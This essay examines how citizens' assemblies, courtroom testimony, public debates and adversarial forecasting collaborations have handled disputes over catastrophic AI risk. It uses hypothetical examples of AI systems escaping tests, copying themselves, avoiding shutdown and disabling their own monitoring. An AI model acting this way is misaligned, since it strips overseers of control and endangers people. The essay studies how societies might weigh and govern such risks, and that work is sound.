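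No citizens' panel seems yet to have heard opposing experts argue about catastrophic AI risk, although interest in the idea has grown. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly. Landemore and Tang note that the heads of several leading AI companies say development should slow down, but none will slow down alone. They compare this to hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others will stay. On this view, companies and countries mainly need reassurance. Outside evaluators could help provide it, but not if the companies hire them and decide how much risk is too much.

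An assembly could take over that last decision. Whether it would slow anyone down depends on whether the AI race is really like a stag hunt. A hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, but a government might prefer winning the race to a shared slowdown, and then no reassurance that others would slow down too would be enough. What governments prefer is largely a factual question, and opposed experts should argue it in front of the assembly before it recommends anything.

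Time is another difficulty. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes in-person assemblies in many countries as preferable, but warns that there may not be time for them and recommends a global consultation held mainly online. This would be faster and a good way to find out what people want, but it would be a poor way to test experts' claims, because the more people take part, the less chance each of them has to question an expert.

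### Setting the acceptable risk

In the August 2026 post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept in return, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Diagnosis needs specialised knowledge and a quick answer, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, Xiyue thinks officials should act within limits that an assembly has set in advance, and an assembly could later review whether they acted legitimately.

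The evidence mostly supports keeping lay panels away from diagnosis. Mock jurors didn't notice a missing control group, and a panel that needs months of preparation and four days to hear witnesses can't help while an AI system is copying itself across the internet. But lay panels need not avoid questions of fact. The Danish panel recorded a disagreement among the economists that the government might have preferred not to discuss, and the Oregon panels seem to get most of their facts right.

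Reviewing an incident also requires facts. Suppose a company's model breaks out of a test and the company says nobody could have foreseen it. An assembly can't decide whether the company behaved responsibly without knowing whether its engineers had warned the managers. Specialists should work out how the model escaped, but a lay panel with access to their messages could judge what the managers knew, since trial juries regularly decide questions like that.

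There is less evidence for the other half of Xiyue's argument, that assemblies are good at setting acceptable risk. Xiyue's main example is France's citizens' convention on climate, whose members started with an emissions target and worked out how to meet it fairly. This shows that citizens can choose between ways of reaching a goal, not that they can decide how much danger to live with. The Swiss assembly didn't set a level of acceptable risk either. The Stanford participants came closer when they made their support for riskier uses depend on safeguards, although a mistaken payment is a much easier risk to think about than human extinction.

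An assembly on catastrophic risk could give conditional answers. Members might say whether they would allow a more powerful model if the chance of permanently losing control were one in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million, and what benefits would change their minds. The way organisers present the risk could sway these answers. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of extinction works out at an average of 800,000 deaths, which sounds much worse than 0.01%, so organisers should give both figures.

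Experts would still disagree about which of those odds was closest to the truth. If an assembly drew the line at one in 10,000 and expert estimates ranged from 0.001% to 20%, the line would fall between them and give no clear policy. The assembly could still decide what should happen while the dispute continues, including whether developers have to prove that a model is safe or critics have to prove that it is dangerous. Marino and Becker's second draft quietly settled that question in the utilities' favour. The answer depends on values, and a random sample of the public has a better claim to decide it than a referee who is editing a list of facts.

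Because nobody can check a level of acceptable risk for accuracy, organisers can instead test whether it depends on which members and experts took part. They could recruit two or three panels separately, give them the same question and let each hear different experts from the same two camps. If the panels all chose roughly the same level, a government would have good reason to take it seriously. If one panel chose 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, the answers would probably reflect the witnesses or a few persuasive members more than what the public wants.

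## AI risk argued in court, on stage and between experts

Nobody seems to have held a full hearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but people have argued the question under various rules. Jurors in a California courtroom heard a little about it in the spring of 2026, but the judge kept them from hearing more. Two audiences gave their views before and after listening to experts. In 2023, twenty-two people who disagreed about the risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed.

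### What Musk's jury could hear

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it during its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI later created a for-profit arm, released ChatGPT and reached a valuation of $852 billion. Musk sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hinder a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

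Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Russell planned to say that AI is a powerful and transformative technology that poses substantial risks unless people get better at understanding and controlling it, and that these risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. He also planned to say that, despite these risks, companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or surpass people at almost any intellectual task.

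OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all of Russell's opinions. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she excluded only his opinion about catastrophe. OpenAI had complained that Russell hadn't examined OpenAI's safety practices, but she thought his other opinions could still help the jury decide whether the company had broken its commitments by pursuing profit.

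The problem with the catastrophe opinion was that Russell's report cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. An expert witness can't simply repeat someone else's statements, because the other side can't cross-examine a person who isn't there. Gonzalez Rogers also relied on a rule that lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

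OpenAI's lawyer had described the estimates differently at a hearing earlier that month. According to Local News Matters, he told the judge that Russell himself had put the risk at 1–3% a year over ten years. That would compound to about 10–26% for the decade. He argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. A court can normally excuse jurors who stand to be harmed by the subject of a case, but human extinction would affect every potential juror.

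Gonzalez Rogers didn't rule that the risk was imaginary or that no expert could ever testify about it. A witness who had made their own estimate, using a method they could defend under questioning, would at least avoid the objection about repeating other people's figures.

On 30 April, a few days before Russell testified, the two sides argued over what the ruling meant. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide that mentioned a catastrophic event. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he read the ruling as banning only numerical estimates. He had some grounds, since the judge had called the opinion prejudicial "to the extent" that it relied on unsupported probabilities. But she had then excluded all of it, and she now told him that Russell couldn't discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

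NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) gives the fullest account of the argument. Molo protested that "we all could die" and that experts all over the world thought so. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that Musk was developing the same technology. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her as adding that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". She said that this trial was not about the dangers of AI, though a federal court might one day hold one that was.

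The judge was probably right to keep AI risk out of the trial. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments to a donor, and the answer didn't depend on how dangerous AI is. In a lawsuit, the judge leaves out facts that the legal claim doesn't need, however important they are to everybody else. Kantrowitz's science court would instead build the hearing around a disputed fact.

Some of the forbidden material reached the jury anyway. When Musk's own lawyer asked him about the worst case, he answered "that AI kills everyone", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Gonzalez Rogers told him not to make such statements again. This was close to the worst way to help a jury think clearly about AI risk, because the jurors had already heard the debate's most alarming claim from a businessman suing his rival and would not hear an expert explain the reasoning behind it or answer questions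 about it.

### Why OpenAI didn't need to prove Russell wrong

Russell took the stand on 4 May. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* lists the dangers he described, from discrimination and lost jobs to chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. He also told the jury that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage, and that this winner-take-all struggle itself threatened humanity.

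The cross-examination of Stuart Russell seems to have focused on whether his testimony mattered to the case. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers narrowed its legal relevance. Russell had described pressures on the whole industry and wasn't there to assess OpenAI's own safety policies, so Musk still had to connect the danger to something OpenAI had done.

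This was a sensible tactic. OpenAI's lawyers did not need to prove Russell wrong if they could show that his testimony was irrelevant, and a long argument with him about loss of control would have brought in the subject that OpenAI had fought to exclude. OpenAI was also badly placed to argue that AI is safe, because Musk and Altman both told the court that they had founded the company to protect humanity from dangerous AI. The sceptical position therefore had no natural advocate in this trial, whereas the science court would give sceptics their own case manager.

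Russell also disclosed to the jury that his fee was $5,000 an hour, about $250,000 in all, or roughly a fifth of his annual earnings (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). A juror could easily hold the fee against him, although it has no bearing on how AI systems behave. The organisers of a hearing could avoid this distraction by paying both sides' experts the same modest rate from a neutral source.

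OpenAI's witnesses had interests too. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who researches AI safety and sits on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety and that he hadn't seen the company put profit first. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, recalled challenging Musk in 2018 over a plan to race towards AGI that Achiam thought was reckless. Musk called him a "jackass". Under cross-examination, Achiam said that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. Anyone listening to an expert on AI risk should know about such interests, but speakers on podcasts and at conferences rarely have to disclose them under oath.

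The lawyers were most effective when they could use a witness's own words. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk. Musk said yes, and then conceded that xAI had the same problem. Microsoft was also a defendant, and its lawyer needed to show that Musk had known the grounds for his complaint more than three years before he sued the company in November 2024. The lawyer got Musk to agree that he generally said what he meant, then showed him his September 2020 post saying that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. Musk answered that Altman had reassured him afterwards, and the lawyer asked nothing further.

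Neither exchange involved a forecast. Savitt's question worked because Musk couldn't easily hold his competitor to a standard that his own company failed to meet, and the Microsoft lawyer's question worked because the posts were dated. A prediction about future AI systems would have given both lawyers much less material for questions.

The trial also showed how much private material a court can obtain. Brockman had to hand over his personal journal, in which he had asked in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A court could demand a company's unpublished safety tests in the same way, but only if they were relevant to a legal claim. Musk's claim was mostly about who had promised what.

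On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, according to AP, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted its finding the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on a deadline, the jurors never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone whether AI is dangerous. The result was therefore not a defeat for people worried about AI or a victory for OpenAI's approach to safety.

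### Two audiences

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and that share fell by about three percentage points after the debate. The organisers declare the side that gains votes the winner, so the sceptics won, even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

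Such a vote is hard to interpret because "existential threat" has no probability threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could reasonably vote either way, and could switch sides without changing that estimate.

At the Harvard event of March 2026, people were asked for estimates, but there was only one advocate. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models might be easier to align than older kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

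Kestin and Soares also wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so the event's only advocate helped to assess its effect. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

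That overstates the change. Respondents picked from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. How much they moved depended heavily on how much they already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
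|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject. People who knew a lot and people who knew little gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards those who knew more tended to give lower ones.

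The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares think this suggests people really updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But newcomers who have just heard one side's best case may feel clearer whether or not that side is right. Like the Swiss assembly members who rated their hosts' neutrality, they can't easily tell what has been left out.

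Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts were better able to appreciate the objections. That is possible, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so there isn't much to explain.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the respondents agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who had just spent an hour with a speaker they came to see might also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though the survey was anonymous.

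People may well become more worried when they hear one advocate, but not when they hear an opponent too. Comparing these two events can't establish that, because they took place nearly three years apart, with different audiences and different questions. A fair test would divide one audience at random, so that half heard Soares alone and half heard him debate somebody like LeCun. It would cost little, and the organisers of a hearing would learn much more from it than from another vote at the end of a debate.

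### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to find out what happens when people who disagree about AI argue for much longer than an evening debate. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Their views hardly converged. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

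The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with a smaller and more intensive adversarial collaboration. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), it recruited eleven people worried about an AI catastrophe and eleven who thought one very unlikely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers found the worried group, all specialists, through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes.

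The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Even these small changes had little to do with the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because they had noticed politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. This counts against Field's suggestion, made after surveying machine-learning researchers, that sceptics just haven't met the arguments. That may still be true of many of those researchers, few of whom are likely to have spent 80 hours on the subject, but the eleven sceptics here knew the case for worry and remained unpersuaded. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so these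 22 participants are a poor guide to how experts in general would respond.

Some of the gap came from the definition of "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable wouldn't count. In a comment on the results, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and he found the focus on extinction "possibly misleading".

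The two groups' estimates were surprisingly close when the questions covered more kinds of harm and a longer period. The organisers asked about a list of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of them was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

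The biggest difference was over timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. So the sceptics also saw danger in AI, but thought it was centuries away. A hearing limited to the risk of extinction by 2100 would have missed this.

Some of the sceptics did not think their low estimates justified doing little. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. On that view, the two sides could agree on quite a lot of policy while still disagreeing about the odds, and a hearing that treated the probability as the main issue would focus on the wrong question.

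### What a good crux is worth

The participants' main job was to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind about AI risk through 2100. Jhrosenberg and colleagues measured how useful each question was, and their results explain much of why the disagreement is so hard to shift.

They illustrate a fairly good crux with a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these have to average out at what she believes today:

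0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged 20% instead, she would already expect to become less worried, so she should lower her estimate now. In the matching example, a sceptic starts at 1%. His event also has a 20% chance of happening, but it would raise his estimate to 3.37%. If it didn't happen, his estimate would fall to 0.41%.

These count as good cruxes even though they leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. One standard measure of information is how much an answer reduces uncertainty. By that measure, the worried participant would learn about 5% of what she would learn from being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and the sceptic about 9%. At least half the people in each group had a question roughly this informative.

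The two groups' best questions mostly differed. Worried participants cared most about whether researchers would make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics cared more about whether AI would help to create lethal technologies or would visibly try to gain power. Solving alignment might greatly reassure somebody who puts the risk at 25% without affecting somebody who never worried about alignment. Popular subjects such as AI's effect on the economy were poor cruxes for both groups.

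The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had developed capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would take a real demonstration much more seriously than a theoretical argument, and worried participants would relax somewhat if years went by without one. Yet Jhrosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

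This disappointing figure has a mathematical explanation. Neither person can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. So if they also agreed on how likely the event was, and the more worried person would stay the more worried whatever happened, they should expect the gap between their estimates to remain the same on average. A crux can be expected to bring such people closer together only if they also disagree about how likely the event is.

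Suppose a worried person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The worried person thinks METR has an 80% chance of finding the dangerous capability, and the sceptic thinks it has a 20% chance. If METR finds it, the worried person goes up to 28% and the sceptic to 3%. If it doesn't, they drop to 13% and 0.5%. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to 12.5 if METR didn't find the capability. It would widen slightly, to 25 points, if METR did, because both estimates would rise and the worried person's would rise by more.

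Percentage points seem the wrong measure for the sceptic, who now thinks catastrophe three times as likely as before. The higher estimate was 25 times the lower one and is now about 9 times. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% has raised their estimate tenfold but closed less than one percentage point of the gap, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention might care a great deal about that tenfold change. The 5% figure therefore somewhat understates how much the cruxes narrow the disagreement.

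One other question, whether their own peers would change their minds, was highly informative for both groups. Jhrosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect trusted peers to change their views only for a good reason. This suggests that one respected sceptic who publicly concedes a point at a hearing might influence other sceptics more than anything the judges write.

The METR question has a 2030 deadline, but it would be worth checking now whether anything has already met its terms. This would take some judgment, because an AI system might copy itself only after somebody told it to, or avoid shutdown in a test with a badly written instruction. Each side would be tempted to read the wording in its own favour. A referee and a few judges could settle such a dispute, because the question is already written down and the participants said in 2023 how much the answer should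 matter to them.

### When opponents can run an experiment

In most adversarial collaborations, scientists who disagree design a study together and see what it shows. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and related fields. Philip Tetlock, who has long studied forecasting, also worked on the AI project.

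Few of the scholars had abandoned their original theory. Usually both sides understood the problem better, often because they had found out when each theory held. One participant said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Another thought nobody had changed their mind because the results weren't statistically significant in either direction. But some did learn they had been wrong about something specific. One team discovered that its own choice of analysis had partly caused a drastic contradiction between its results and the existing model.

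The projects took more effort than ordinary research, largely because the two sides had to agree in advance on what to measure. Serious personal conflict was rare, and most scholars thought the finished work was better than their usual research. But the sample was skewed towards good experiences. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard from a third of them, and none of those who replied had abandoned a collaboration. Scholars who couldn't stand their opponents were presumably more likely to give up.

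Still, the survey makes the AI result less surprising. Even scientists who could run a decisive experiment and who completed the project rarely gave up their theories. The forecasters had no experiment to run, so eight weeks of argument were unlikely to produce more agreement than psychologists usually get from new data.

### Stubborn worldviews or missing evidence

Jhrosenberg and colleagues' results support two different explanations of why argument had so little effect. One is that the groups had different worldviews, which no amount of discussion about AI was likely to change. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim that humanity will suddenly end needs extraordinary evidence. The worried group reasoned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought our prospects would be grim once AI became much more capable than we are. They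 were also more willing to trust arguments with many logical steps, which the sceptics thought had little value for predicting the future.

If that's right, cross-examination will expose the disagreement without resolving it. An advocate could get a worried expert to admit that the argument for extinction risk has six steps and that none has been tested on a superintelligent system. Sceptics in the audience would find this admission devastating, while those worried about the risk would reply that the lack of testing is the problem.

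The other explanation is that the decisive evidence hadn't arrived yet. In spring 2023, GPT-4 was only weeks old, and there were few real examples of AI systems resisting human control. Sceptics said demonstrations would shift their views. Some of the worried participants did change their estimates that spring, in response to events rather than arguments. On this reading, the collaboration took place too early, and repeating it every couple of years would be better than giving up.

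Participants did not expect what they might learn by 2030 to resolve most of their disagreement about 2100, which makes it hard to blame that disagreement on a lack of evidence. The sceptic in the illustration would go from 1% to 3.37%, a large change for him but still far below 25%. Perhaps the participants hadn't thought of the right questions, and Jhrosenberg and colleagues invited readers to suggest better ones. But they also point out that if a single question could settle so large a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

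People are also bad at predicting how they will react to things they haven't seen. A sceptic who expects to raise their estimate from 1% to 3% after watching an AI system evade its operators might raise it to 20%, or might find reasons to dismiss the case. The only way to know is to record the prediction and check it later, which the collaboration has made possible for its 22 participants.

The 2022 tournament gives an early hint of how much a check like this could resolve. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute looked at the forecasts that had come due. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. The superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%, but AI reached it. Across all the tournament's subjects, though,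 neither group was clearly more accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions weren't noticeably more or less worried about human extinction than people who did badly.

The sceptics underestimated how fast AI would improve, which should make them less sure that the danger is centuries away. They can't infer from that error how often a very capable system would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everybody, or how well governments would respond. These questions were also among the main points of disagreement in the 2023 collaboration, and a forecaster who was wrong about mathematics competitions could still be right about all of them.

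## What a verdict does, and the rival ways of advising governments

A hearing on AI risk would probably leave the biggest forecasts unsettled, but its judges would still publish a finding that governments, companies and journalists would use. In 1976 some critics of the science court worried less that people would ignore its findings than that people would believe them too readily.

### A supreme court of science

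The biologist Barry Commoner called the proposal "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science", according to Jurs. At the Leesburg meeting, critics asked whether a little-known scientist could challenge what amounted to a supreme court. Nelkin thought readers would forget the judges' caveats and take a finding as more definite than they intended. Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams feared that people would assume a fair procedure had produced an accurate answer, a problem they called "false validity".

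A verdict could discourage further research without any censorship. Suppose the judges in the power line dispute had found no evidence of harm in the existing studies, none of which had lasted more than five years. A newspaper reports that the court has cleared power lines. A funding agency then rejects a twenty-year study because the question looks settled, and nobody collects the evidence that might have proved the judges wrong. Critics at the time warned that scientists with minority views would find it harder to get funding.

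Kantrowitz answered that every finding would be provisional. Under the procedure outlined in *science court experiment*, a statement by the court would be valid only until new evidence arose, and each session would produce an account of what was known and unknown. He also wanted the court to avoid policy recommendations. In an exchange of letters with Hurwitz in a physics magazine, he wrote that if the court failed to avoid them, "its influence will be destroyed".

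That is a good answer to Commoner, since a court that expects to be corrected isn't dictating what is true. It is a weaker answer to Nelkin, because people can treat a provisional finding as final. The 1976 design let judges suggest further research, but someone must also have a duty to reopen the question. An AI hearing could make each finding expire. For example, a finding about how a model behaves in a test could lapse when the developer releases its successor, unless someone shows that the successor behaves the same way.

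People seem to defer more to a finding when they can't check it themselves. CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* reports on 58 cases with expert panels studied by Joe Cecil, who also worked on the review of the breast implant panels. In 56 of them, the court's ruling followed the thrust of the panel's findings. Some of those judges would presumably have reached the same conclusion anyway, but this is still a lot of influence for non-binding advice. The head of the FDA, by contrast, overruled the aspartame board, and he had many agency scientists to help him check its findings. Most ministers reading a finding about AI would, like the judges, have little ability to check it.

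The authoritarianism objection also applies to the committees that governments already use. Pamuk told Undark that since at least the 1970s and 1980s, scientific advisers have normally argued in private and then presented a united front. A united front looks more final than a hearing record, where anyone can read the losing side's case.

Mazur's remedy was to drop the judges. By 1993, he also wanted to keep science courts in universities, where they would teach students and help researchers study how scientific advice works. A university seminar won't become an official authority on what is true, but governments could easily ignore it. That seems a serious drawback for a question as urgent as AI risk, when better rules could reduce the same danger.

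### What makes people accept a verdict

In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier (2014) blames the proposal's failure partly on psychology. He thinks people accept a court if they believe it gets the facts right and gives the parties a proper say, and that earlier designs sacrificed the parties' say for accuracy. His own science court would hear lawsuits rather than policy disputes. It would have judges who understand science, a jury, and court-appointed experts whom both sides could cross-examine.

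He tested these ideas in four online experiments with American adults. In the first, 142 people imagined themselves as potential litigants and read about a woman who sued a drug company after its blood pressure medicine apparently made her stomach bleed. Half read that each side would choose and pay its own expert, could quietly drop any expert it didn't like, and could cross-examine the other side's. The rest read that the court would appoint one independent expert, whom neither side could cross-examine.

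Participants then answered five questions about accuracy, such as how likely the court was to uncover the true facts, and six about legitimacy, such as whether people could make their points. On a seven-point scale, the procedure run by the parties scored 4.23 for accuracy and 4.77 for legitimacy, while the one run by the court scored 5.09 for accuracy and 3.82 for legitimacy. The same pattern appeared in a version with 55 people and a criminal case about a dog bite, and in a repeat of the drug case with 241 people.

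In the last two experiments, which used the same 280 people, Sevier added his own design and one in which the parties had to choose their experts from an approved pool:

| Procedure | Preference | Perceived accuracy | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side picks its own expert and can cross-examine the other's | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| The same, but experts come from an approved pool | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
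| The court picks the expert, with no cross-examination | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |
| The court picks the expert, and both sides can cross-examine (Sevier's design) | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |

The mixture came first on every measure. People evidently like cross-examination, but they trust the result more when the witness isn't working for either side. Drawing experts from an approved pool made little difference as long as the parties still chose and paid them. So certifying the experts in an AI hearing probably wouldn't reassure the public much if a company could still pick its own from the certified list.

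Perceived accuracy mattered more than perceived legitimacy. A one-point rise in the accuracy rating went with a rise of about three quarters of a point in preference, compared with a third of a point for legitimacy. Sevier also calculated that the two together explained nearly half of people's preference for his mixed court, but his calculation doesn't seem to show this. His coefficients match the averages in the table if he numbered the four procedures from most party-run to most court-run, with his own third. If so, he explained part of why people tended to prefer court-run procedures, not why they liked his best.

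The comparison also didn't test Sevier's scientifically trained judges or his jury, because it varied only how the experts were chosen and questioned. Participants spent ten or fifteen minutes on an imaginary lawsuit and never learned who won, so the study couldn't show how losers would respond, and their acceptance matters most. Sevier's theory is also a doubtful explanation of what happened in the 1970s, because no science court was set up for the public to reject.

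Pamuk predicts that her science court, with its citizen jury, would make policies more legitimate because people would feel less left out of decisions. Sevier's ratings give this some support, but they measure confidence in a procedure, and people can be confident in a procedure even when it has made a serious mistake. Sevier opens with the example of Sally Clark, an English lawyer tried for murdering her two baby sons. An eminent paediatrician put the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million, which he got by multiplying 1 in 8,543, the figure for one death, by itself. That is correct only if the deaths are independent, which they may not be, because brothers share genes and a home. The jurors, the lawyers, the judge and several appeal judges missed the error, and Clark spent more than three years in prison.

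### Equal time for unequal evidence

People may accept a verdict because both sides got an equal hearing, but equal treatment can itself mislead them. A hearing needs two sides, so its organisers have to find someone to argue each one, however few scientists support it, and give both the same time and the same right to attack. In the mock trials, an opposing expert made people doubt sound research as well as flawed research, and in the law student experiment the side with the weaker case searched harder for evidence. A group that wants to delay a decision may therefore succeed without winning the hearing, because appearing alongside its opponents can be enough to leave the audience thinking that scientists are divided.

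The best-known recent case comes from American climate policy. In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that a "red team" write a critique of a major climate assessment and a "blue team" answer it. The teams would go back and forth, and a commission would then hold public hearings on where they agreed and disagreed. The proposal closely resembled the 1976 science court. Scott Pruitt, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took up the idea and talked of televising the debate.

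Many climate scientists were appalled. They pointed out that their work had already been through repeated hostile review, and that a televised contest would give a small minority half the airtime. The White House chief of staff, John Kelly, stopped the plan, so the effect the hearings would have had is unknown.

Eight years later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers to write a report on climate change. All five, including Koonin, were known for doubting mainstream conclusions about how dangerous it is. Their report of about 150 pages came out in July 2025. The EPA cited it in proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars.

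More than 85 scientists answered with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of picking convenient studies and misrepresenting others. The National Academies, America's main scientific advisory body, concluded that the evidence of harm had become stronger since 2009. Wright dissolved the group in September, after two campaign groups sued. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires committees to meet openly and have a fair balance of members. Congress had hurriedly exempted the National Academy of Sciences from the same law in 1997. The EPA repealed the finding anyway in February 2026, arguing mainly that it lacked the legal power to regulate these emissions.

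The ruling dealt with how the department had set up the group, not who was right about the climate. The group wasn't much like a science court. It had one side, no cross-examination and no neutral judge, so its failure is better evidence against letting a minister hand-pick the experts than against hearings. A science court might have helped, because the group's five members would have had to defend their choice of studies in public.

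But the episode supports part of the objection. Five people wrote something that took more than 85 people to answer properly. A hearing would have saved some of that work, because judges could have asked about the worst errors first. It would also have given five dissenters the same standing as an entire field. Scientists who refuse to take part in a hearing aren't necessarily hiding a weak case, although the scientists who defended the power lines gave much the same reason for refusing.

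### Whether the objection applies to AI risk

One answer to the charge of false balance is that AI risk has no expert consensus comparable to the one on climate change, so a two-sided hearing would not misrepresent one. AI researchers' estimates of the risk vary so widely that two opposed advocates would give the public a more accurate picture than a single official number. Weighting each side by how many researchers support it would also be a poor way to correct the balance. Climate scientists' majority view rests on decades of measurements and tested predictions, whereas many of the machine-learning researchers who dismiss AI risk, or worry about it, have barely studied it.

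The other answer is that false balance can also arise in disputes about AI, but on different questions. Experts may be divided about what AI will do in 2050 but have no serious disagreement about what a particular model did in a test last month. If the logs record that a model disabled its own monitoring, giving half a day of a hearing to denying it misleads people as surely as giving half a day to denying that the planet is warming.

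Choosing the two sides can also mislead viewers. If the organisers picked Yampolskiy and LeCun, viewers could think the field consists of two extreme camps with nobody in between.

In the climate debate, doubt mostly helped people who opposed limits on emissions. In an AI hearing, it would help whichever side didn't have the burden of proof.

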